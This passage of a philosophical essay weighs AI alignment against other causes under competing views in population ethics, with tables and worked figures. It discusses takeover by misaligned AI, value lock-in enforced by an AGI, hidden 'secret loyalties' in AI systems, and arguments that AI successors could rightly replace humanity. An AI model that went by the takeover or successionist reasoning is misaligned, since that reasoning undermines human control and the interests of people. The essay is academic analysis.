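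If OpenAI's commitment is read as a claim about the value of control alone, then with Bostrom's 1,400 years and no discounting, it makes sense only if losing control removes nearly all of each year's value. The commitment is easier to defend as a precaution. Nobody can know in advance that a ruler will be benevolent or stay that way, and people who have given up control can't correct the mistake. On that reading, control is valuable mainly because it protects lives and welfare, and the numbers from the earlier sections apply.

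### What alignment work can prevent

Alignment work addresses sudden takeover directly, because systems that do what their developers or users intend won't seize power on their own. It does much less to prevent a gradual loss of control. Every AI system could follow its instructions perfectly while firms and governments replace their workers and officials with AI and lose their reasons to care what people want. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that aligning individual systems is "not sufficient".

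Successful alignment could even speed up the loss of human control. A government has more reason to replace its soldiers with machines if the machines reliably obey. And a system aligned with its owners' intentions may help them dominate everyone else. Bales lists a separate route to disempowerment in which a group of people uses AI to seize power, and alignment research alone can't prevent that.

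Some political safeguards do depend on alignment. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that argue for people's interests, which would be useless if the delegates were disloyal. They also want AI systems to produce laws and decisions that people can understand. Their other proposals need legislators more than engineers: measuring how many major decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical ones, restricting AI ownership of property, and taxing AI revenue to support people and keep them involved in important work. OpenAI's proposed limits would keep the gap in ability between people and AI small enough for people to overrule the AI.

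All of these measures have a cost, and the more a rule costs, the more firms gain by evading it. Kulveit and colleagues expect restrictions on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, and say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Countries that adopt such restrictions alone may also fall behind those that don't, leaving the most powerful economies in the states where people have the least control.

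## Values fixed for the long term by AI

Political orders change because rulers die, officials disobey, rivals invade, and children reject their parents' beliefs. AI could remove all these causes of change and leave one set of values governing the world for a very long time, a state called value lock-in. Most people living under those values would be born long after someone chose them. The argument for preventing a bad lock-in is therefore mainly about future people, but it doesn't depend on the view that there should be more of them.

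### How a set of values could last

The most detailed account is *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost any mental work a person can. MacAskill retells their argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The argument starts from a hypothetical world in which one government or alliance is dominant and wants its constitution to last indefinitely.

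1. Engineers align an AGI so that it understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal. Computers can copy software exactly, so the goal need not blur as it passes from one generation to the next.
2. The government gives this AGI the power to enforce the constitution. Police and military robots obey it, look out for anyone building disloyal machines, and consult it when a rule is unclear.
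3. The government stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy it.
4. The working systems go on learning, which might change their goals. The government therefore reloads the original from time to time to check them, as if the US Supreme Court could ask the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they had meant.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that such an institution could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. They claim only that this would be feasible if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set the institution up and let it defend itself. The method also depends on successful alignment, because an AGI that only seemed to accept the constitution would preserve some other goal. An outside force might still overthrow a well-built institution, or the institution might stop because its own values required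 it to.

MacAskill adds other ways the same result could come about. Rulers might live indefinitely or copy themselves. He imagines a Stalin whose copies fill the Politburo, the police and the army. People might also design their successors, including AI systems, to endorse the existing order. Such a regime would need no surveillance because nobody would want to rebel. If people settle other star systems and defending one proves much easier than attacking it, the first division of the stars could last as long as civilization does.

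A regime wouldn't need all of this technology at the start. A government secure for ten years could use that time to make itself secure for the next 20, and use those 20 years to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He expects the variance in how good the future might be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, he gives a chance of over one in three that an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely rapid AI progress, begins within ten years. Both figures are his personal judgments.

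### Would the values really stay fixed?

In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the two weakest points of his own argument that this may be the most important century in history. He called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it, a gap that *AGI and Lock-in* partly fills.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), objects that immortality doesn't make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change a great deal, and old software decays. This objection is partly answered by the fact that an AI system, unlike a firm, could be checked against a stored copy of the original. But the check works only if engineers can tell what a system values and the people in charge still want to run it. Hanson also doubts that any one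 power could impose its values everywhere without a sudden leap ahead of the rest, which he thinks unlikely. MacAskill expects AI progress to accelerate so sharply that even a small lead could become decisive.

Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, attacks the condition that most of the great powers agree, because he finds it utopian to expect near world peace while the climate is changing. He also denies that technology naturally makes values uniform, since the invention of writing led to an explosion of new ideas. MacAskill's example of a culture still open to many values is the Hundred Schools of Thought in ancient China, and Schliesser points out that historians also call this era the Warring States period. He argues that MacAskill neglects how diversity of values depends on institutions and on the absence of empire. This is a good objection to a lock-in that the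 great powers agree on, but it is weaker against one country that wins a race to AGI, or against several countries that each fix the values of their own territory.

### Two futures of the same size

Greaves and MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), use lock-in to answer people who reject totalism. They describe how a misaligned AI might take over, or how an authoritarian leader might conquer the world with an obedient AI and hand control to it before dying. Either ruler might settle other stars and create a vast workforce, since almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources. Perhaps that workforce would consist largely of AI systems whose well-being also matters. If the population will be large either way, preventing these outcomes improves future lives without increasing their number.

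The table describes a case in which AI fixes the world's values and 100 generations of 10 billion people follow, a trillion people in all. Each person has a lifetime well-being of 80 under good values, 20 under poor ones and −20 under terrible ones. Different people are born in each future, and the choice between futures does not affect anyone now alive. The entries show how strong a reason each view gives for choosing the better future, in units of well-being.

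| View | 80 instead of 20 | 20 instead of −20 |
|---|---|---|
| Totalism | 60 trillion | 40 trillion |
| Critical-level view | 60 trillion | 40 trillion |
| Average and variable-value views | Same as totalism | Same as totalism |
| Wide person-affecting view | 60 trillion | 40 trillion |
| Procreation asymmetry, narrow version | None | 20 trillion |
| Narrow person-affecting view | None | None |
| Presentism | None | None |

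The first four rows agree because these views differ over how to value extra people, and no future here has more people than another. A critical-level view subtracts the same amount from each future. The average view divides by the number of beings who ever live, which is also the same in every future, so the ancient Egyptians and any distant aliens no longer affect the ranking.

The agreement extends to the comparison with bed nets. If $1 billion of nets saves 200,000 children and each gains a life at 50, the total gain is 10 million units. Spending the same money on alignment would match this if it had a one in 6 million chance of moving the world from the 20 future to the 80 future. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.1% or more, and estimate that $1 billion would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. Together, these figures imply a reduction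 in risk of at least one in 100,000, which is 60 times what is needed. They admit that no hard evidence supports these estimates.

The values don't have to last for all 100 generations. Suppose each generation has a 10% chance of abandoning them, after which the two futures become equally good. The values then last about ten generations on average, and the break-even rises to one in 600,000. If the chance is 50%, the break-even is one in 120,000, which is still easier to meet than the presentist's one in 41,500 for preventing everyone's death. Hanson and Schliesser give good reasons to doubt that values will stay fixed for a million years, but the case for preventing a bad lock-in could still hold if they lasted for a century.

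### When the sizes differ

In practice, good and poor values are unlikely to lead to populations of the same size. For example, a regime with poor values might settle more planets and create 10 trillion people with a welfare of 20 each, while a regime with good values might create 1 trillion with a welfare of 80 each. A totalist prefers the first future because its total welfare is 200 trillion, compared with 80 trillion in the second. An average utilitarian prefers the second unless there is a very large background population. The argument from lock-in avoids disputes about population ethics only to the extent that the choice of values doesn't affect how many people will exist.

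A ceiling on value also weakens the argument. If a life at 80 counts as one good life and a life at 20 as a quarter of one, the good future is worth 750 billion more good lives than the poor one. With the earlier ceiling of 100 billion lives, the gap shrinks to about 8 billion, because even the poor future nearly reaches the ceiling.

On the other hand, the same reasoning might apply to extinction. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilization. If all life on Earth ended, he puts the chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe at about 50%. Preventing human extinction would then mostly affect who lives here, and he suggests its long-term value might be 75% lower than people usually assume.

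AI takeover raises this problem more directly, because the AI would probably build its own civilization. Anyone who opposes a takeover for the sake of the long-term future has to believe that this civilization would be worse than a human one. MacAskill sees no strong reason to trust that judgment while refusing to judge between, say, a world dominated by the United States and one dominated by China. An AI civilization might also contain no conscious beings. Its population would then be zero for moral purposes, and the comparison with a human future would again depend on whether extra happy lives add value.

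### What person-affecting views keep

The presentist's figures in the table are zero on the assumption that people alive today never experience the new values. Suppose instead that AI fixed those values tomorrow and everyone had 40 years left. Choosing values that make a 70-year life worth 80 units rather than 20 would then be worth about 34 units to each person, or 280 billion in all. If people lived the further 1,400 years in Bostrom's model, the choice would be worth about 10 trillion, a sixth of the totalist's figure for the trillion future people. Lives that long would make lock-in much more important to a presentist, although a child saved by a bed net would gain the extra centuries too.

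*Person-affecting views may be dominated* (2019) describes the possibility that technology could split one mind into two. If both continued the original person's life, both might count as people who already exist. Repeated splitting could then produce an enormous population that even a person-affecting view would have to count. Whether a copy of someone is still that person is disputed, so the result depends as much on the philosophy of personal identity as on engineering.

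Narrow person-affecting views compare how the same person fares in different outcomes. Different people would be born under good values than under poor ones (the non-identity problem), so on these views poor values can be worse only for people already alive or conceived. Greaves and MacAskill call such views implausible for this reason. Their objection will not persuade someone who already accepts this consequence, but few people could accept it for the −20 future. Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* describes a person-affecting view that supports the procreation asymmetry. The narrow version of the asymmetry gives a strong reason to avoid the −20 future but no reason to prefer 80 to 20.

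Some wide views match the people in one future with those in another and compare each pair, so a world where everyone has welfare of 20 is worse by 60 per pair than a world where everyone has 80. Parfit (2017), in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, instead treats a life worth living as a benefit to the person who lives it. This approach also favours the world at 80, but it counts creating extra happy people as a benefit. The matching approach is therefore the better choice for someone who cares about the quality of future lives but is neutral about their number.

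People who agree that one future would be better than another may still have no duty to bring it about. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen imagines a woman, Hiroko, who can conceive now or wait a year. If she conceives now, her child will have a good life, but a less good one than the different child she would have after waiting. Most people think she may have the first child rather than none, and may have none rather than the second, so it is hard to see why it would be wrong to have the first instead of the second. Mogensen accepts that it would be better to wait but doubts that she must. He also argues that large stakes don't create a duty here, because if Hiroko faced this choice over and over, the total difference in well-being would become enormous, yet each choice would remain permissible.

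This matters more to a government that wants to compel people to pay than to a donor who has already decided to give and only needs to know which future is better. Mogensen's argument also concerns lives worth living, so it does not justify fixing values that would make a trillion people miserable.

### Alignment to the wrong values

Aligning an AGI is the first step in locking in values, so successful alignment makes it easier for people to fix their own values for the long term. *Here Are The Pathways* lists "successful alignment to bad values" among the ways AI could help someone establish a totalitarian regime. Another is a secret loyalty, a hidden objective that makes an AI system serve a particular person or group. Such a system may technically be perfectly aligned with whoever planted the objective.

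Ignoring deaths in a takeover, suppose a misaligned AI leads to the 20 future. An aligned AI leads to the 80 future if many people share control of it, but to the −20 future if a tyrant controls it. Alignment then raises expected well-being if the chance of tyranny is below 60%. But on a view that counts only bad lives, nothing is wrong with the 20 future, so any chance of tyranny makes alignment harmful. Thomas's soft versions of the asymmetry avoid this result because they always permit whatever maximizes expected well-being.

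A donor who wants to maximize the average in this example also has to compare alignment with efforts to keep control widely shared. The gains below assume that alignment is 95% likely to succeed and that the chance of tyranny is 10%.

| Work | If a tyrant's future is −20 and a misaligned AI's is 20 | If a tyrant's future is 20 and a misaligned AI's is −20 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the chance of alignment by one point | 0.50 | 0.94 |
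| Lower the chance of tyranny by one point | 0.95 | 0.57 |

If reducing either risk by a percentage point takes the same resources, which kind of work does more good therefore depends on whether human tyrants or misaligned AI would be worse. One reason to fear tyrants, according to MacAskill, is that people who become dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic and might torture their enemies for entertainment, whereas many misaligned systems would be indifferent to people. But an indifferent AI could still create miserable workers, and nobody has good evidence about which of the two outcomes would be worse.

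### Limiting power and keeping options open

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that people who care about the long term shouldn't focus only on existential risk, because they can also influence whether and when values become fixed, and which ones. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the paper, replied that most lock-ins that matter would leave the future less than 10% as good as it could have been, and would therefore count as existential catastrophes anyway. That is true of the −20 future in the table, but not of the 20 future, which has a quarter of the best future's value. Yet the loss of well-being from getting the 20 future instead of the best one is larger than the loss from falling from 20 to −20.

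Much of the work to prevent a human lock-in is still technical. *Here Are The Pathways* proposes auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, securing their training, and stopping outsiders from planting corrupted training data, along with legal limits on surveillance. A company's alignment researchers could do most of this, but only if they treat the company's leaders as a possible threat. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026), MacAskill favours having a coalition of democracies build superintelligence, which he considers safer than leaving it to any single actor.

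William MacAskill wants to postpone permanent choices. Fixing today's best guesses about morality would make any errors in them permanent, and people in most past centuries would have made terrible choices had they done the same. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for* introduces his term "viatopia" for a society on course for a very good future without having decided what that future is. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) surveys actions that might help but warns that nobody has examined them in depth. A reader's review, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, says that many of these actions may achieve nothing but that they should do some good on average.

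To keep its options open, society may have to lock in some institutions, such as protections for free speech, so that no one can lock in everything else. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox. He has also considered a "long reflection", perhaps lasting centuries, in which people debate what a good future would be before they settle the stars. Hanson replies that any central power strong enough to hold back competition for that long could cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent. This seems the most serious danger in MacAskill's proposals, and it is a reason to protect existing checks on power rather than create a new world authority. Schliesser's emphasis on institutions that prevent empire supports the same conclusion. Such checks are worth having even if Hanson is right that permanent lock-in is unlikely, because a tyranny that lasts 30 years still does great harm to people now alive.

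A government that expects its rivals to fix worse values has a reason to fix its own first. MacAskill suggests that two countries could build a treaty, which need not be permanent, into their military and police AI. Each would have to verify what the other's systems were trained to do, which would require much better methods for reading an AI's goals from its internal settings. Alignment researchers are trying to develop such methods, so their work could help countries control their own AI and avoid a race to fix their values.

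## Where the views recommend different work

If misaligned AI killed everyone, it might then build a civilization with far more minds than humanity ever had. Suppose those minds were conscious and lived well. A presentist would count only the 8.3 billion deaths. A totalist would also count the new lives, which could make up for nearly all of the loss in Bostrom's original argument. Totalism might then support alignment no more strongly than presentism does.

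### Would happy successors make up for the loss?

The researcher Matthew Barnett thinks this possibility undermines the usual case for delaying AI. Advocates of delay say that it sacrifices little compared with the future it protects, and that extra time for safety research would lower the risk. Barnett accepts this reasoning for an asteroid, which would leave no civilization behind. But he argues that civilization would continue without us after an AI takeover, so a utilitarian should count only the difference in value between an AI-run future and a human-run one. He finds that advocates of delay rarely argue that this difference is large, and he concludes that most of them rely on an attachment to the human species, which utilitarianism doesn't support.

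Barnett thinks concern for people now alive doesn't justify delaying AI. He supposes that a ten-year pause would halve a 2% risk of catastrophe. During the pause, about 680 million people, or 8.3% of the world's population, would die of other causes, while everyone's risk from AI would fall by only one percentage point. The comparison assumes that AI medicine would have saved all of them, but in Bostrom's model of optimal delay, an immediate launch is also best when the risk is that low.

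Barnett is right that a totalist needs a further premise. But that premise can be the factual claim that AI systems would create less well-being than people would, which needn't involve favouritism. Barnett examined this premise in a related post, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, and two alignment researchers, Rohin and Ryan, defended it in replies.

Rohin offered a toy model with a million possible sets of values, a thousand of which people hold, including utilitarianism. An aligned AI gives each of the thousand equal weight. A misaligned AI's values are a random draw from the million, so the expected weight on utilitarianism is one in a million instead of one in a thousand. Barnett objected that we don't know our grandchildren's values either, and that utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago. Rohin answered that future people will share much more of our background than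 an AI would.

Barnett's better objection was that AI values wouldn't be random. Developers train their systems on human writing and reward them for behaving helpfully, and they would keep doing so even without alignment researchers. But Rohin pointed out that if this training works, the developers have partly succeeded at alignment.

Ryan expected most well-being to come from deliberate efforts to create it, and very little as a by-product of economic activity. On that view, the outcome depends on whether anyone with resources wants to create good lives. Even if only 10% of people did, they might be able to buy computing power cheaply from the other 90%, who would be competing for land on Earth or the best-looking stars. Barnett replied that people might prefer to stay few and rich while AI systems multiplied, and that an AI that makes itself happy for selfish reasons adds as much well-being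 as one that acts from altruism.

Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* points out that even if most AI systems had better values than most people, the ones that seized power might not. An AI that takes over probably has much worse values than the typical AI, just as a human who takes over is probably worse than the typical human. We also know less about AI values than about human values, so the worst AI systems could be further from the average.

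Ryan guessed that the future would be worth less, by his own standards, by a factor of 5 to 20 if it were left to other people and 20 to 100 if it were left to misaligned AI. On those guesses, an AI-run future is worth about a fifth to a quarter of a human-run one. A totalist who agreed would keep most of the original reason to prevent a takeover, because it would still forfeit at least about three quarters of the astronomical value of a human-run future.

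Barnett doubts there would be any loss. In the discussion of the same post, he put the chance that alignment work does harm by utilitarian standards at over 30%, and maybe over 40%. Suppose an AI-run future has a 60% chance of being a tenth worse than a human-run one and a 40% chance of being a tenth better. The expected loss from a takeover would then be 2% of the future's value. Bostrom's figure of 10 million years of delay for one percentage point of risk would fall to 200,000 years, so a maximizing totalist would still accept any delay people could realistically arrange. But if the chances were equal, the only remaining loss would be the deaths of people now alive.

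Barnett therefore removes the main advantage of the totalist case for alignment, though he doesn't refute it. When a catastrophe was assumed to leave the universe empty, the conclusion held despite even enormous errors about the facts. Once successors count, a modest change in a probability that nobody can measure could reverse it. Presentists don't have this problem because they give the successors no weight.

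### Christiano's good successors

Paul Christiano asked which misaligned systems, if any, we should be content to leave in charge. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction has zero value, a good successor must be worth at least nine tenths as much as an aligned AI.

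Christiano warns that sympathy is a poor guide to which systems meet this standard. An AI may deserve kind treatment and still have worthless goals, and companies may soon be able to build systems that seem more sympathetic than people. He thinks comparing AI to a corporation is just as accurate as comparing it to our children, as optimists do, and he imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of some strange equivalent of profit.

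His own example of a good successor is deliberately far-fetched. In it, people simulate the evolution of a civilization, test whether it would hand over power to others in the same position, and give it control of our world if it passes. If every civilization that faced a 10% risk of extinction did this, they would in effect swap worlds instead of risking extinction. One reader objected that the test might be about as hard as alignment, since we would have to predict how aliens would behave without being able to simulate everything they might do.

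Christiano guessed that misaligned AI pursuing its own goals would recover about 25% of the value lost through misalignment, though he thought he might revise the figure to zero or above 90% on further reflection. He would build an aligned AI even if a good successor were available, because handing over control is irreversible and people who keep it can study the question for longer and create successors later. He would keep the good successor as a fallback in case alignment proves too difficult.

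This seems the best answer to Barnett because it doesn't require anyone to know which civilization would be better. But it assumes that people would use their control well. If they locked in poor values soon after aligning their AI, they would lose the option that alignment was supposed to preserve.

### Replacing humanity on purpose

Some people would welcome AI successors even if humanity could safely survive. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls for a new humanism to oppose them. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that such ideas spread because presenting replacement as desirable or inevitable relieves the distress of thinking about AI risk. That might explain their popularity without settling whether they are true.

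*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller, 2017) argues that once people can design artificial creatures that live much better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should arrange our own extinction to make room for them.

Shiller assumes that artificial minds could have whatever makes human lives valuable, including love, creativity and joy, and that designers could fairly easily leave out ageing, cruelty and other faults that evolution gave us. Most people share his starting judgment that it would be wrong to benefit ourselves a little if future generations would lose far more, even if our choice changes who is born. He sees no good reason to accept this but deny that we should greatly benefit future generations when we would give up little. Giving the future to happier beings would be such a benefit.

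The argument doesn't need totalism because it compares the quality of two possible sets of future lives, as the argument for preventing a bad lock-in did. Someone who prefers a trillion people at welfare level 80 to a different trillion at 20 will find it hard to explain why it matters whether the happier trillion are human. Strict presentists can reject the argument because they give no weight to future generations. So can people who hold the narrow version of the procreation asymmetry, provided future humans would have lives worth living. Shiller considers it extreme to say we owe future generations little.

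He rules out force and suicide, though, so he isn't defending an AI takeover. He would let humanity dwindle over generations, with artificial companions for the last people. He leaves open whether we have a duty to do this and doesn't think anyone should stop people from having children. His plan also depends on whether designers can give an artificial mind the character they intend, so its supporters have a reason to fund alignment research.

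One could object that we should improve human beings instead. Shiller replies that building new minds would probably be easier than improving existing ones, and that even perfected humans would need a great deal of land and food. Another objection is that humans add to the world's diversity. Shiller replies that artificial beings could differ from one another far more than people do, and that a small human population would be enough to preserve the species.

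Shiller's assumptions are harder to defend than these replies. He himself calls it "very reasonable" to doubt that we could ever know whether we had created minds like ours. If the successors felt nothing, humanity would have given up its future without benefiting anyone.

Others object that people are entitled to prefer their own descendants. *Why I am not a successionist* accepts very gradual change in which each generation endorses the next, much as our ancestors evolved from apes. Its counterexample is a group of chimps who raise llamas for meat. The llamas become intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimps and take over the planet. The post favours a future with human descendants even if it contains less total well-being.

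*Eigenism* (2026) bases a similar conclusion on relationships. On its account, new minds come to matter to us as they join an existing community, and they matter most when they bring something irreplaceable to it. Billions of interchangeable AI systems would therefore be a poor substitute for humanity. But this account seems to give too little weight to a miserable AI with no ties to anyone.

Barnett doubts that people care very much about the human species. He imagines two scenarios. In one, everyone alive enjoys another 100 years in utopia and then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone has two brutal years and a painful death, and new humans replace them. Barnett suspects that most people would choose the first. They probably would, but the first scenario gives them a far better life that lasts 98 years longer. To test how much they value humanity's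 survival, one would have to ask how many good years they would give up for it.

### Refuges and recovery plans

Alignment research could save both people alive today and future generations. Shulman and Thornley use the term "pure longtermist goods" for projects that improve humanity's long-term prospects but do little for people now alive. Their main example is a refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilization.

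Suppose a refuge costs $1 billion and holds 1,000 people. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone outside, and that the people inside would then have a 10% chance of rebuilding a lasting civilization. The refuge saves ten existing people in expectation, at $100 million each. This is far more than the $7 million to $11.8 million that the American government might pay to prevent a death. Bed nets would save 200,000 people for the same money.

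The refuge also has a one-in-1,000 chance of saving humanity. If 10¹⁷ people could live in the future, that chance is worth 100 trillion lives to a totalist. Under the earlier ceiling of 100 billion lives, it is worth about 92 million, still 460 times as many as the nets save. For someone who values humanity for its own sake, the refuge is a better buy than nets if humanity's survival is worth more than 200 million lives. The corresponding threshold for alignment research was 7.7 billion lives on Shulman and Thornley's less cautious estimate. With these invented numbers, valuing humanity for its own sake strengthens the case for refuges more than the case for alignment research.

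Under the procreation asymmetry, the survivors' happy descendants add nothing to the case for the refuge, so the reason to build it is no stronger than the benefit to the ten existing people.

Shulman and Thornley's test is whether citizens are willing to pay for a policy on moral grounds. The government could build this refuge under that test if Americans would each give about $3 for humanity's survival.

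Plans for recovering from a disaster that leaves many survivors are easier to justify. If $1 billion of emergency food supplies would save a million Americans after a nuclear war, and the chance of such a war is 1%, the supplies save 10,000 people in expectation, at $100,000 each. A government should buy them, although a donor would save more lives by buying malaria nets.

Neither project is a good substitute for alignment. A refuge might protect people from a pandemic, but a hostile superintelligence could probably find it, and survivors could hardly rebuild civilization while the AI remained in control. A totalist worried mainly about AI therefore has much less reason to build refuges than one worried about engineered diseases.

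### Alignment, global health and animal welfare

Comparing causes becomes harder once animals are included. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, addressed this problem in a series of reports, *The CURVE Sequence*. The series examined alternatives to maximizing expected value, such as contractualism and risk aversion. It also tested the common claim that anyone who maximizes expected value should put existential risk ahead of everything else.

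Rethink Priorities built a model that compares projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. A user enters a range for each uncertain input, and the model calculates the range of possible results. Many of the inputs are moral. The most important one for animals is a species' welfare range, an estimate of how good or bad its experiences can be relative to a human's.

The results don't support the common claim. With welfare ranges close to the organisation's own estimates, only the least plausible of the existential-risk projects was ten times as cost-effective as campaigns to free hens from cages. The others were about as cost-effective as the campaigns or up to ten times worse. Results were similar when the existential-risk projects were compared with a hypothetical project to improve the water in shrimp farms. Even with much lower welfare ranges, many of the plausible existential-risk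 projects were less than ten times as valuable as the work for animals.

However, the model's default settings cover only the next 1,000 years. A reader of *Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model* complained that this was extremely short for a totalist but several times too long for the common-sense case for reducing existential risk. Thorstad's formula shows how much this time limit matters.

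| Extinction risk | Value of one percentage point less risk this century, with no time limit | The same, counting only 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in every century | 50 billion years of life | 45 billion |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.01% | 80 trillion | 82 billion |

The 1,000-year limit makes little difference if the risk stays high, because humanity probably won't last that long anyway, but it removes 99.9% of the value if the danger soon passes. A totalist who expects the danger to pass should therefore reject the default setting, and would then rank reducing existential risk far above helping the hens. Another Rethink Priorities report, on the value of preventing extinction, covers how long the benefits last and whether a safe period will follow a dangerous one.

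The figures for animals are just as sensitive to assumptions. One reader assumed that chicken campaigns could be anywhere from half as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities to 100,000 times as cost-effective, with each tenfold step equally likely. This gives a 75.5% chance that the campaigns are at least ten times as cost-effective. If the range ended at 100 instead of 100,000, the chance would be about 43%. If hens matter a tenth as much as Lifland assumed, his figure of $450 per human-life equivalent rises to $4,500, about the same as the figure for global health.

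In May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) turned this research into a fund that divides donations among global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. Rethink Priorities considered moral weights, discounting, attitudes to risk, uncertainty about AI and ways of combining different ethical views. The fund is for donors who want their money to do the most good but don't want to choose a cause or a moral theory themselves.

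### Dividing effort when unsure which view is right

A donor who is unsure which moral view is correct could maximize expected moral value. They would multiply each option's value on each view by the probability that the view is correct, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total.

Under this method, totalism tends to determine the decision. Suppose that totalism and presentism give the same weight to saving one existing person, that 10¹⁷ future lives are at stake, and that $1 billion of alignment work lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million, as in Lewis's project. The work is then worth about 100 billion lives under totalism but only 8,300 under presentism, while spending the same amount on nets saves 200,000 under both. The donor should therefore fund alignment if totalism has at least a two-in-a-million chance of being correct. Few people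 are sure enough that totalism is false to fall below that threshold, so someone who rejects it would still have to act almost as if it were true.

One remedy is to rescale the theories so that the difference between the best and worst options is the same under each. Another is Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's moral parliament, in which the donor imagines giving each view delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the totalists can't win simply by saying that more is at stake.

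The invented scores below compare four uses of the same money. The compromise scores well on every view but highest on none. It might be work that makes AI safer and also protects people and animals alive today.

| View | Probability | Alignment research | Bed nets | Hen welfare | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism | 20% | 10 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Presentism | 50% | 4 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| A view focused on suffering | 30% | 3 | 1 | 10 | 7 |
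| Average score | | 4.9 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 7 |

If the scores are comparable across views, the compromise has the highest expected moral value. But if a totalist point is worth a million presentist points, the totalist scores decide the result, and alignment research scores 10 to the compromise's 7. The method therefore favours an option that is good on every view only when no view has much larger stakes than the rest.

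Suppose the delegates in the parliament will divide the money by their share of the seats if they can't agree. Alignment then gets 20%, nets 50% and hens 30%. This division scores 2.3 for the totalists, 5.8 for the presentists and 4.1 for those focused on suffering, so all three groups do better with the compromise, which scores 7. If the compromise scored only 3, the totalists would still accept it but the others would refuse, and the donor would split the money.

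The parliament has problems of its own. Nobody has settled how the imaginary delegates should bargain, and their agreement could depend on what happens if bargaining fails. Totalist delegates might also trade away their say on everything else for more alignment funding, which would let them direct more than 20% of the budget with only 20% of the seats. The parliament still seems the better guide for a donor who doubts totalism, because it gives alignment a substantial share without basing the whole budget on a view the donor thinks is probably wrong.

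### The views and the choices

The table summarizes the views' verdicts on five kinds of work. "Yes" means that a view gives a good reason to do the work, though other work may be a better use of money. Satisficing has no row because it mainly affects how much people must do, whatever they value. Limiting concentrated power has the widest support, and the views disagree most about refuges.

| View | Fund alignment research | Delay deployment | Build refuges | Reduce suffering risks | Limit concentrated power |
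|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism | Yes, often first | Yes, even for a long time | Yes | Yes | Yes, if bad values would last |
| Presentism | Yes for governments; donors may do better with nets | Briefly or not at all, unless the risk is high or AI would extend life only a little | Rarely | Only for those alive now | Yes, if a tyranny could come soon |
| Procreation asymmetry | At most as strongly as presentism, for preventing extinction | As under presentism, unless it affects future misery | No | Yes, strongly | Yes, against regimes that would make people miserable |
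| Suffering-focused views | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear, possibly harmful | Yes, first | Yes, against cruel rulers |
| Average and variable-value views | Yes, if past lives and animals count and future lives will be better than average | Yes, on the same conditions | Yes, on the same conditions | Yes | Yes |
| Critical-level view | Yes, if future lives will be above the level | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition | Yes | Yes |
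| Bounded value | Yes, if the money clearly lowers the risk | Yes, within limits | Yes, if they are likely to work | Yes, within limits | Yes, but less strongly |
| Totalism with aversion to risk | Yes, if it prevents terrible futures | Yes, if it makes terrible futures less likely | Possibly harmful | Yes, first | Yes |
| Contractualism | Required of developers, optional for donors | Yes, until the system is acceptably safe | Little reason | Yes, where individuals face serious harm | Yes |
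| Valuing humanity for its own sake | Yes, but the priority depends on how much survival is worth | Yes | Yes, strongly | Yes, so that humanity flourishes | Yes, for the same reason |
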